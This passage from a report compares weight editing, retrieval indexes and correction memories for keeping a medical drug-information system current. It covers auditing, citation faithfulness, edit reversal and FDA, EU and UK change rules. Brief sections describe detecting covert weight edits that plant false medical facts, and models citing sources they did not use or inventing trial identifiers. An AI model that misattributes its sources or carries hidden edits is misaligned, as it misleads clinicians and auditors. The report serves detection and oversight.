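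The two studies changed the weights for different purposes. AlphaEdit inserts one answer at a time, while DPO can teach a model to favor one kind of answer over another. Wu and colleagues suggest that their training may have improved the models' use of retrieved text. *MedKIT* gives this some indirect support, because DPO was worse than ordinary continued training at teaching models new facts, which makes newly learned facts a less likely source of the benefit.

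If so, a developer could train the model once to follow current official text and then update only the documents. If the benefit came from learning the particular recommendations, the developer would have to retrain the model after each change. The weights and the index would also need to change on the same day, or they would conflict again until both were updated.

Wu and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities because they trained and tested the models on the same 195 recommendations, though in different scenarios. It would be better to train a model on some revisions and test it on others. ChronoEvo is already split this way, with 1,367 revisions for training, 171 for development and 171 for testing, and no guideline appears in more than one group. However, Zeng and colleagues did not train any models on it.

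## Whether an update can be traced and withdrawn

Even a carefully tested system will sometimes give a wrong answer, and someone has to find out why. Suppose that in December 2026 the Ohio hospital's system tells a pharmacist to check a blood count before dispensing clozapine, a requirement that ended in June 2025. An auditor would ask what information the system contained that day, who had changed it and on what authority, and what the answer was based on.

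| Auditor's question | Edited model | Index | Correction memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system hold that day? | A file of weights, which nobody can read as a list of facts | A set of dated documents, plus the model's own weights | A list of corrections, plus the original weights |
| Who changed it? | The person named in a separate edit log | The person who loaded or replaced the document | The person who wrote or approved the entry |
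| On what authority? | The official text, if the log links the edit to it | The document itself, if it is official | The official text, if the entry links to it |
| What did this answer rest on? | Unknown, though a rerun without the edit can show whether it mattered | The passages in the prompt, the model's memory, or both | The matching correction, or the original weights if none matched |

An edited model depends most on outside records, because its weights don't include the author, date or source of an edit. An official label already includes its version, effective date and country. A correction in a system such as SCR is readable, but it is usually a developer's summary, so it needs a link to the official text to be authoritative.

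### The records each system needs

The developer of an edited model has to keep the original weights and log every edit in order. Each log entry must include the triple, the official document behind it, the people who wrote and approved it, and the software and settings used. It must also include the random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, because ROME uses randomly generated opening text to compute its key. A hash, a short code that changes if a file changes, can link each answer to the exact weights that produced it.

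With these records, an auditor can run the pharmacist's question through the model versions from before and after an edit. If only the later version recommends the check, the edit caused the error, either directly or as a side effect. Because models often choose words partly at random, the auditor may have to repeat the question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

An index needs to record both the date a rule took effect and the date the document entered the index. If the hospital had loaded FDA's notice on 20 June 2025, a week late, its system would still have given the old rule on 16 June. An auditor who saw only the notice's effective date, 13 June, would wrongly conclude that the system had the new rule when it answered.

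For each answer, the operator should also save the question, the search filters, the passages in the order the search returned them, the full prompt and the model's version. Saving the documents alone is not enough, because a new embedding model or a new way of splitting labels can change the search results. A hospital that rents a closed model can't keep a copy of the weights and may be unable to reproduce an old answer, so the saved prompt and answer may be its best evidence.

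A correction memory needs to store the text, source, author and dates of every entry, and the version of the classifier or threshold that decides which questions match. The log should include the closest entry to each question, even when the system did not apply it. Otherwise, an auditor couldn't tell whether the correction was missing or had narrowly failed to match. MedREK gives the model learned prompts that people can't read, so its operator would also need to keep the sentence each prompt was made from.

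### Do citations make retrieval auditable?

Advocates of retrieval point out that a reader can check a cited answer without seeing any logs. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, argues that this check requires knowing whether the source exists, supports the specific claim, and suits the reader's circumstances, and that ordinary citations often establish only that the source exists. For example, a link to the European letter on clozapine could support a claim about blood tests but still be the wrong source for a pharmacist in Ohio.

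Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to test automatically whether cited sources support the medical statements in a model's answers. They tested seven models, and 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from their sources, according to a summary in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, the sources did not support about 30% of individual statements. The figures for whole responses look worse partly because one unsupported statement fails the whole response. If 30% of statements lacked support and the errors were independent, only 17% of five-statement answers would have full support.

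A newer test, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), examines Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. It covers 3,474 overviews on medical topics, containing 24,060 statements. The researchers could check 12,175 statements against their citations, and the cited pages supported 47.1% of these. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation, so cited pages supported about a third of the two groups combined. The researchers judged support using HallOumi, a program that estimates whether a text supports a statement, so some of these judgements will be wrong.

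*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions. Nearly all the agents' citations led to real sources, but GLM-5.1 invented many clinical-trial identifiers. The table shows how well the real sources supported the claims, as judged by GLM-5.1.

| Model | Real citations | Support the claim | Partly support it | Do not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
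| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |

A second judge, Opus 4.7, gave GLM-5.1 an even higher rate of unsupportive citations (64.9%) and the other two lower rates (13.0% and 7.6%). Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in a paper. The researchers found no link between unsupportive citations and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, so a reader could not find these citations by looking for weak answers.

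These figures come from the open web and from research questions, where sources are harder to match to claims than in a set of drug labels. In the NICE system that Lewis and colleagues built, the source text supported about 99% of claims. That measure is more lenient in one respect, because it compares each claim with the whole source text rather than the passage cited beside it. Still, the contrast suggests that a curated index greatly increases the share of claims that sources support.

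A developer can make citations easier to check by requiring a word-for-word quotation with each one. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) evaluates this approach for clinical claims. It measures how many claims have a citation, how many quotations match the source exactly, and how many claims the quotations fully or partly support. Software can check the match, but an exact quotation may still not support the claim. For example, a sentence from the clozapine label about weekly testing does not support a claim that the pharmacist must see the result.

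*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes checking each claim in a long answer, so that a reader can trace every claim to its source and the system can correct those that fail.

### Legal tools and overruled cases

Law is a close parallel, because a real court decision can be the wrong source if another court has overruled it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three retrieval-based legal research products. They wrote or collected 202 questions, registered them before the main test and checked the answers by hand. Seventy of the questions concerned differences between jurisdictions, overturned cases or recent developments.

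The researchers judged whether an answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. The table applies their categories for sources to the correct statement that US pharmacists no longer have to check a blood count before dispensing clozapine.

| Category | Source given for the statement |
|---|---|
| Grounded | FDA's notice that the REMS has ended |
| Misgrounded | The European letter on blood tests |
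| Ungrounded | None |

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, grounded answers to 65% of questions. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two products. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, meaning refusals or answers without sources, to more than 60% of questions.

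LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues argue that this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that was still valid but described the overruled one, and displayed a positive symbol beside the citation. A clozapine system could make the same mistake by citing a hospital protocol that is still in use but repeats the old REMS rule.

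The researchers think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because to notice them a lawyer has to open the source, understand it and assess its authority. But the percentages are old. LexisNexis released a second version of its product after the tests, and all three products may perform quite differently now.

### Did the cited passage shape the answer?

A model can give a correct answer and cite a document that supports it without having used that document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model might instead answer from memory and then add a plausible source, which is called post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) introduced a test for this.

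Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer a question using five passages and to cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from one sentence of the answer to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked again with the original source still in the prompt.

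In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of statements in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. The added words caused the change, since without them the model would have cited that passage for none of these statements. The researchers also tested three models that developers had made from Qwen2.5-7B by training it to search for answers and rewarding correct ones. None cited detectably more faithfully, though the test could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

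Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words are in it. The test is better evidence that citations follow matching words than that the model answered from memory. It also covers only small models and one prompt.

Evidence from inside a model points the same way. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found that whether a model adds a citation and whether it took the statement from the cited passage are two separate matters, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*

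If a model answers correctly from memory and cites the current drug label, the citation looks right until the label changes. After the operator replaces the document, the model may repeat the old answer and cite the new version. An operator could check for this in advance by changing a rule, such as the interval between blood tests, in a test copy of the label. If the model gives the old interval and cites the altered label, the answer did not come from that text.

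### Finding an edit in the weights

An auditor may have no log of a model's edits, or may suspect that someone made an edit without recording it. Inserting false medical facts into a model has left its general test scores unchanged, so normal scores do not rule out tampering.

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes classifiers that use a model's internal vectors and output probabilities to detect whether a particular fact was edited. The classifiers worked reliably on two models and four editing methods, even with little training data. But the auditor has to name the fact to check, which is difficult when any of thousands of drug facts might have changed.

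Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to discover an edit without such a hint. Their program, EditScope, puts an edited matrix into the model, feeds in a fixed, meaningless input, and trains some of the other weights until the model outputs the edit's new object, such as "Glasgow" for a false statement about an army's headquarters. After training on 600 edited matrices, it predicts the new object for matrices it has not seen.

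| Editing method | Model | New object identified |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 91% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 3% |

The failure with AlphaEdit is a serious limitation because developers have more reason to use AlphaEdit than ROME for long sequences of edits. The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit makes the new object less prominent in the weights. Each test matrix also contained only one edit, but a model kept current with FDA decisions would contain hundreds.

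Even a correct result could be of little use. For clozapine, all five triples would have "not required" as their new object, so finding those words would not reveal which requirement had changed, or for which drug. The researchers also tried to identify the relation in ROME edits. They chose correctly among 30 relations for 65% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 27% in Llama 3. These methods may help detect tampering, but they can't replace a log or recover the official document behind an edit.

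### Why subtracting an edit can fail

If the auditor finds that one edit was wrong, the developer might try to withdraw it by subtracting the change it made to the weights. This restores the matrix exactly if no other edit has followed, but it can fail if one has.

In the two-dimensional example of ROME, the first edit made the key (1, 0) return (0, 1). The change to the matrix was

D₁ = [[−1, 0], [1, 0]]

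where each inner bracket is a row. A second edit now makes the neighbouring key (0.6, 0.8) return (1, 0). Because of the first edit, this key was returning (0, 1.4), so ROME adds a correction of (1, −1.4) to its output. The developer then discovers that the first edit was a mistake and subtracts D₁.

| State of the matrix | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
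| After the first edit | (0, 1) | (0, 1.4) |
| After both edits | (0.6, 0.16) | (1, 0) |
| Both edits, then D₁ subtracted | (1.6, −0.84) | (1.6, −0.6) |
| Saved original restored | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Saved original, then only the second edit | (1.24, −0.48) | (1, 0) |

Subtracting D₁ breaks the second edit, because ROME calculated that edit for a matrix that included D₁. The second edit's key now returns (1.6, −0.6) instead of (1, 0). The key (1, 0) does not return its original output either, because the second edit changed that too.

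Subtracting an old edit's weight change leaves a later edit intact only if that change has no effect on the later edit's key. AlphaEdit protects the keys of earlier edits from later changes, so subtracting an old change should approximately undo that edit. But the subtraction could still break later edits, because AlphaEdit can't protect a key that the developer has not yet edited.

### Restoring a saved model

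Restoring a copy of the model saved before the mistake undoes the mistake exactly, but it also removes every later edit. This works well when the mistake is in the latest batch. For an older mistake, the developer must restore the copy and replay all the later edits except the wrong one. In the last row of the table, replaying gives the second edit its full effect. The output for the key (1, 0) still differs from the original because the second edit affects it, but it is the output the model would have had without the first edit.

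Replaying 614 of a year's 615 edits would take less than two and a half hours at the 14 seconds per edit that Ren and colleagues measured for AlphaEdit. Storage is also manageable, since weekly copies of a model with 8 billion weights would take up about 830 gigabytes a year at two bytes per weight. Testing is likely to take more work than either, because the replayed edits produce a new set of weights that may change other answers.

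The batch-equivalent method published in November could make replaying unnecessary, because each edit adds its own terms to the method's two running totals. A developer could in principle subtract the unwanted edit's terms from the totals and recalculate the weights. For a single edited layer, the result should be the same as making all the other edits at once.

### Reversing edits without the original weights

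Someone who receives an edited model may not have the original weights. Youssef and colleagues tried to undo edits using only the edited weights. They used singular value decomposition to split each edited matrix into components and deleted the strongest ones. ROME's changes have to be prominent to override the old answer, so those components should contain much of the edit.

For single ROME edits, the best setting made the model's next token match the original model's in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5. After the researchers deleted 15 components, Llama 3 did about as well as the edited model on six general language tests.

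AlphaEdit edits were again harder to reverse. The best result for a single edit in Llama 3 was 64%, which required deleting 2,162 components from each edited matrix. With 1,000 edits by MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the best results ranged from 47% to 81%, depending on the model and method.

Deleting components also removes all the edits at once. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to withdraw only chosen edits. Their method keeps the strongest components but shrinks individual entries within them. It adjusts the shrinkage until the model's answers about the chosen facts resemble those of a version with the strongest components deleted. A penalty limits changes at words other than the end of the subject's name.

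They made 100 edits to each model and withdrew 50 of them. They also tried re-editing, which used AlphaEdit to push the 50 facts back towards their original answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on ZsRE. "Restored" is the share of withdrawn facts whose next token matched the original model's, and "kept" is the share of the other 50 edits whose next token still matched the edited model's.

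| Original editing method | All edits removed: restored | Kept | Re-editing: restored | Kept | Selective shrinkage: restored | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 79% | 4% | 61% | 86% | 73% | 87% |
| MEMIT | 57% | 4% | 38% | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| AlphaEdit | 44% | 11% | 40% | 46% | 41% | 49% |

Selective shrinkage worked well on ROME edits. With AlphaEdit, it restored fewer than half of the withdrawn facts and disturbed about half of the edits it was supposed to keep. It also had no consistent advantage over re-editing. For AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3 on CounterFact, the two methods restored about the same number of facts, but re-editing kept 79% of the other edits, compared with 57% for selective shrinkage.

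Withdrawing a single edit was easier. When the researchers re-edited one of 100 ROME edits in Llama 3 on the ZsRE dataset, more than 99% of the other edits stayed the same, but the original answer returned in only 77% of cases. The developer also has to specify which facts to reverse. A developer who has kept the original weights and a complete log of edits can do much better by restoring those weights and reapplying every edit except the withdrawn one.

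### Withdrawing a correction or a document

A correction memory such as SCR needs no replay because its entries are separate. In GRACE, if a conflict with the deleted entry had reduced a neighbouring entry's radius, the operator also has to reset that radius.

Deleting an entry restores the answer that the original weights produce. If the hospital deleted a badly worded correction about the clozapine REMS, its model might again generate instructions for pharmacists to check blood counts. The operator should usually replace such an entry rather than delete it.

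In an index, the operator can mark the faulty document as withdrawn and reinstate the version it replaced. The operator also has to restore the old version's passages and their vectors, and remove the end date it was given because of the newer version. None of this changes the model's weights or affects updates in other documents.

The right procedure depends on why the operator is withdrawing the update. If someone loaded a draft label by mistake, the system should never use it to answer a question. If a regulator reverses a genuine decision, the document should stay in the index with an end date, because it still describes the rule that applied until then. In both cases, the operator should keep a copy outside the searchable index so that an auditor can reconstruct earlier answers.

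Rolling back the index does not remove cached answers, which some systems store to reply quickly to common questions. After the hospital withdraws a faulty clozapine document, a pharmacist could still receive an answer based on it. To prevent this, the system can record the identifiers of all the passages in each cached answer's prompt, then delete the answers linked to the withdrawn document. Recording only the cited passages could miss some of these answers, because a passage can influence an answer without being cited.

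Reinstating the old version of the document also leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the hospital had fine-tuned its model on the faulty document as well as indexing it, the model could still repeat the error whenever a search failed, or even with the correct text in its prompt. The hospital would have to restore the earlier weights too, then ask the pharmacist's question again with and without the official documents.

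## How medical device rules treat changes to weights and to sources

Suppose a company starts selling the Ohio hospital's system to other hospitals and wants to update it every week. If the system is a medical device, the company may need FDA's permission before it releases some of those updates. It doesn't have to ask each time if FDA has already authorized a plan that covers them.

### When software that answers drug questions is a device

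Under US law, whether software is a medical device depends on what it is for, whatever technology it uses. FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to an August 2026 discussion paper quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The same language model can therefore be part of a device in one product and not in another.

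Congress has excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. In the guidance, FDA also considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgment, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

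Showing sources helps a product meet the review condition. If a product shows a pharmacist FDA's notice and the current label alongside the answer that clozapine no longer needs a blood-count check before dispensing, the pharmacist can read both documents and decide whether they support the answer. An edited model produces the same answer from its weights, which nobody can review. Its developer could add a link to the official document from the edit log, and that might be enough, since the pharmacist needs to check the recommendation and not the calculation behind it. But the product would then have to match each answer to the right document, which is most of what a retrieval system does.

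The source also has to support the answer, and the reader has to be able to judge it. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so a version of the clozapine system for patients could not use it, even if it showed the same sources. According to Arnold & Porter's advisory, FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk for this reason.

A product can also drift beyond its intended use. A pharmacist might first ask about the REMS and then ask whether a patient with a neutrophil count of 900 should stop treatment. The second answer directs care much more strongly. *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), describes a similar problem. One company tested TORTUS, a product that writes up medical consultations, on real notes. About 39% showed signs of content outside the product's purpose with its safeguards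 off, and 20% did with them on. A drug reference tool could likewise start acting as a device even if nobody changed its weights or its index.

### What a change plan contains

A company that changes a cleared device normally has to notify FDA again if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) provides an exception. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan have three parts:

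- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

FDA reviews the plan together with the device's application, and the company can then make the listed changes without filing again. FDA (2025) explained the limits in its clearance letter for UpDoc, a diabetes product. If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must file a new notification. Without one, the device legally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded". The company must also review, approve and document every design change, even when FDA doesn't need to see it.

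UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician enters a treatment plan, the patient reports blood sugar and symptoms by typing, chat or voice, and the software calculates the next dose from that plan. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes UpDoc's change plan, which lets the company keep drug facts current by adding references to newly approved insulins and updating dosing ranges to match clinical guidelines.

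The software must pass all of the company's automated tests before each release. Clinical experts review the changes, and users receive a summary. Records must link each change to the reason for it and to the tests that validated it. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. A language model that samples its words at random can give different outputs for the same input, so UpDoc's plan is only a partial precedent for the clozapine system.

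### Has FDA cleared a device with a language model?

UpDoc's maker and FDA's parent department have also given conflicting accounts of whether FDA has ever cleared a language-model device. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency found UpDoc (K253281) substantially equivalent to an existing device on 23 December 2025 and authorized its change plan. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced on 25 June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared software device to use large language models that talk to patients. But in September, a spokesperson for the parent department told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI.

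The clearance letter and the two summaries never mention a language model. They describe a conversation service that collects data and a separate clinical service, and FDA classified the whole product as a drug dose calculator. A language model may well handle the conversation while ordinary software calculates the dose. In that case, both statements could be defensible if the spokesperson was counting only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function, but neither side has explained the difference this way.

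FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't settle the matter either, because FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and acknowledges that it is incomplete. The agency plans to explore ways of tagging devices that contain foundation models, large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The record so far shows that FDA has cleared a product whose maker says it uses a language model, but not that FDA has cleared a language model to answer questions about drugs in its own words.

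### Two illustrative plans

The table outlines a plan for each kind of weekly update to the clozapine system. Both plans are illustrations that FDA has not reviewed.

| | Weekly label refresh | Weekly weight edits |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned modifications** | | |
| Covered | New, replaced and ended US drug labels and FDA notices | New answers about US drug facts, using one named editing method with fixed settings |
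| Not covered | Other countries, journal articles, patient users, or a new model, prompt or search method | The same, and any other editing method or more than 1,000 edits in force |
| **Methods** | | |
| Preparation | Software matches set-ids, versions and dates to FDA's archive, and a pharmacist reads each notice that overrides a label | Two pharmacists turn each official change into triples and list the exceptions |
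| Implementation | The company builds a new index beside the old one | The company applies all current edits to the original weights in one batch |
| Tests of the new fact | The search finds the new rule for today and the old rule for last year, and the answer keeps the exceptions | Reliability, generalization and portability, including questions about past dates |
| Tests of everything else | Questions whose retrieved passages have changed | All test questions, including each drug's doses, warnings and foreign rules, and general abilities |
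| Reason to block release | An answer about today that states a superseded rule | The same, or a new error in an answer that should have stayed the same |
| Rollback | Last week's index | Last week's weights |
| **Impact assessment** | | |
| Main risks | A missing notice, the wrong product's label, or a rule separated from its exceptions | Damage to related facts, or worse reasoning from text |

The plan for weight edits starts from the original weights each week to avoid the damage that builds up over successive edits. It applies all the current edits in one batch, which makes it easy to leave out one that proved wrong, but the batch can still damage closely related facts.

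Both plans also need a time limit for updates. If FDA ends a requirement on a Tuesday and the company updates its product every Monday, users could receive the old rule for six more days. The company would want permission for urgent updates between the weekly ones, with a shorter set of tests written in advance.

The largest difference is in how much the company has to test. Suppose it keeps 5,000 test questions, and this week's new labels change the retrieved passages for 150 of them. For the other 4,850, the model receives exactly the same prompt as last week. The refresh can't have affected those answers, apart from the chance variation that was there before. (Adding documents slightly changes the word weights in a keyword search, so some unrelated questions may retrieve different passages. Comparing the old and new prompts catches these too.)

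This shortcut doesn't work for weight edits, because every prompt passes through the edited matrix and any answer could change. The company would have to grade all 5,000 answers each week, or 260,000 a year, compared with 7,800 a year for the label refresh. A correction memory such as SCR is closer to the label refresh. When SCR finds no relevant correction, the model receives only the question, so the company can identify which answers a new correction could have changed.

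The comparison works only while the model, prompt template and settings stay the same. It also identifies answers that may have changed, but doesn't show whether they are right.

Neither plan could copy UpDoc's requirement that the software pass every test. Suppose the model gives a bad answer by chance once in 1,000 questions. The probability of a perfect score is then 86% for the label refresh (0.999¹⁵⁰) and 0.7% for the weight edits (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Requiring a perfect score would block almost every weight-edit release, even if the edits had done no harm. The plan would have to set an acceptable error rate and allow none of a short list of dangerous errors, such as confusing the neutrophil thresholds for stopping and resuming clozapine.

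FDA wrote its guidance to support repeated improvements to AI devices, so a plan can cover changes to a model's weights. The label refresh would still be easier to defend because, like UpDoc's plan, it updates reference material and leaves the part that produces the answer unchanged. The impact assessment for weight edits would have to cover every answer the model might give.

### FDA's questions about generative AI

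FDA has not decided how to treat either kind of update in a generative AI device. It published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. FDA states on its page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any policy change. The paper also leaves open whether its ideas would require new legal powers.

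The paper would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Among FDA's examples, as reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the scale, while advising a patient how to adjust insulin is high, although both only provide information. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer about REMS enrolment would usually matter less than a wrong neutrophil threshold. A company might therefore need stronger evidence for some clozapine answers than for others, even though they all come from one label.

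FDA is also considering a set of standard tests for these devices. One would count false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure, and another would cover current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions. A device could then fail because its facts were old, even if its software worked as designed.

Arnold & Porter's advisory lists models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the components that FDA expects to change over a device's life. The agency is considering a range of controls for such changes, from only documenting the change in the company's own quality system to getting FDA's authorization first. PCCPs are one option in between, and the agency asks which changes should fall under each control.

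Adding a new label to the index may not count as a change in retrieval strategy, since the system still searches the same way. If FDA treated the addition as routine maintenance, the company could update a retrieval product's facts by documenting the change only in its internal records; if FDA considered it a change to the device, the company would want a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). It would be hard to argue that weekly weight edits are routine maintenance, because they change the model itself.

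Many products depend on a model from another company, which can update it without asking the device maker. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's position is that the maker must evaluate the finished device, including any outside model. The agency asks how makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. These updates affect retrieval products in particular, since they often use another company's model. In the illustrative plan, an unannounced model update would invalidate the comparison of prompts, and the device maker would have to grade all 5,000 answers again.

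The paper also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". A model developer would give FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. Innolitics lists some of the information FDA wants, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, and any commitment to announce updates. The file would not authorize the model for any use. FDA recognizes that developers have little incentive to disclose this information, and asks what would make the scheme useful.

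Another proposal would let FDA accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This suits products whose facts change weekly, because the version tested before launch is soon out of date. Innolitics strongly supports the trade, but it also sells the engineering and regulatory work that companies would need. A regulatory consultant is more doubtful in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). FDA has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

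*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 3 November that the agency had received hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part risk scale with some refinements, and asks FDA to exclude from it software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want makers to be responsible for safety and performance, because makers are best placed to evaluate their products. On that view, if a pharmacist trusted an outdated clozapine rule in a company's index, the company would be responsible rather than the pharmacist.

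Formal guidance may take months or years. According to Covington's alert, FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. But the agency authorized the first PCCPs in 2020, before Congress had written them into law. A company with a weekly label refresh could therefore get an answer from FDA through its own application before any general policy exists.

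### European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also favours changes planned in advance. High-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, need a new assessment after a substantial modification, defined as a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition applies equally to weights and documents, so either weekly update could avoid a new assessment if the company had planned and documented it from the start. High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they operate.

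These duties come on top of the EU's medical device regulations. Morgan Lewis (2026) reported in May that manufacturers would get extra time to meet the AI Act's obligations but would still have to comply with both sets of rules. The law firm expects AI requirements to appear in the device regulations or in related rules and guidance.

Stricter limits may apply to medicine manufacturing. A draft annex to the EU's manufacturing rules, published in July 2025, covered only static models, which do not learn from new data during use. It also advised against using large language models for critical manufacturing tasks. Under that draft, neither retrieval nor weight editing would make a language model acceptable for those tasks.

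### An NHS change plan in the UK

The MHRA's AI Airlock lets companies and regulators try out rules on real products. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products. One was Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that uses a language model to write hospital discharge summaries. The tool's trial change plan covered prompts, reference data, foundation models and monitoring settings. For each kind of change, the plan set out the trigger, the evidence needed and who had to approve it.

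Under a plan like this, a new clozapine label would be a change to reference data, while editing the weights would be closer to changing the foundation model. But the MHRA found that the type of change does not determine how significant it is. Replacing one foundation model with another could be minor if both belong to the same family and reason similarly, and major otherwise. Likewise, a label update might only correct a manufacturer's address, or it might change a neutrophil threshold, which could alter treatment for thousands of patients.

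Safe Summarisation's plan used the same measures for monitoring and for approving changes. They included the rate of invented content, the share of statements that the source supports, and completeness. The plan blocked any proposed change that missed a threshold on these measures. The clozapine system could use the same approach, with particular emphasis on completeness.

The MHRA also warns that a statistically detectable change may not matter clinically. For a drug system, it matters just as much that an overall score won't show one dangerous change among 5,000 answers. The Airlock confirmed that a language model judge is not enough on its own and that clinicians need to calibrate automated scores.

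UK law had no formal provision for change plans during the trials, and the participants described this as a significant barrier. The government has since published draft regulations that would introduce them. Latham & Watkins explains that a software manufacturer could set out its expected changes in a plan. The draft applies only to products that an Approved Body, an independent assessor, must review, which leaves out the lowest-risk class of devices. The MHRA's report recommends that the agency add guidance on the scope of changes, acceptance criteria, version control and rollback.

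## What a regulator could verify

Change plans leave most of the testing to the company. An outside inspector reviewing a weekly update to the clozapine system would want to know whether the system holds the right content, whether it answers correctly from that content, and whether anything else has changed. The inspector can check some of this by reading files, but the rest requires asking the system questions and grading its answers.

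| Check | Index of documents | Corrections stored as sentences | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right content | Inspection | Inspection, with some judgement | Questions only |
| Correct answers | Questions only | Questions only | Questions only |
| Nothing else changed | Inspection where the prompt is the same as before, questions elsewhere | Inspection where no correction matched, questions elsewhere | Questions only, on every subject |

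### Comparing the system with the official register

A retrieval index is the easiest to inspect. A program can use set-ids and version numbers to confirm that the index has the latest version of every FDA label it should cover. It can also flag any document in the index that FDA has replaced or never published. An index that still treated version 14 of Aurobindo's clozapine label as current would fail this check, because version 15 took effect in December 2025.

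The comparison covers only what the register contains. FDA's February 2025 announcement on clozapine was not part of any label, so the inspector would need a separate list of such announcements. The inspector should also read a sample of the stored passages, since splitting a label can separate a rule from its exceptions.

An inspector can't make this kind of comparison with an edited weight matrix. The inspector can compare the company's edit log with the register, and can rerun the logged edits on the original weights to see whether they produce the deployed file. (Rounding differences between processors might prevent an exact match.) But the log shows only the changes the company tried to make. At the 74% reliability that Ren and colleagues measured for AlphaEdit, a model could get about 260 of 1,000 edits wrong even if the log were faultless.

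With SCR, someone has to judge whether each stored summary matches the official text. The side weights in WISE and MEMOIR are as unreadable as edited weights.

### SmartGuideline in the first AI Airlock pilot

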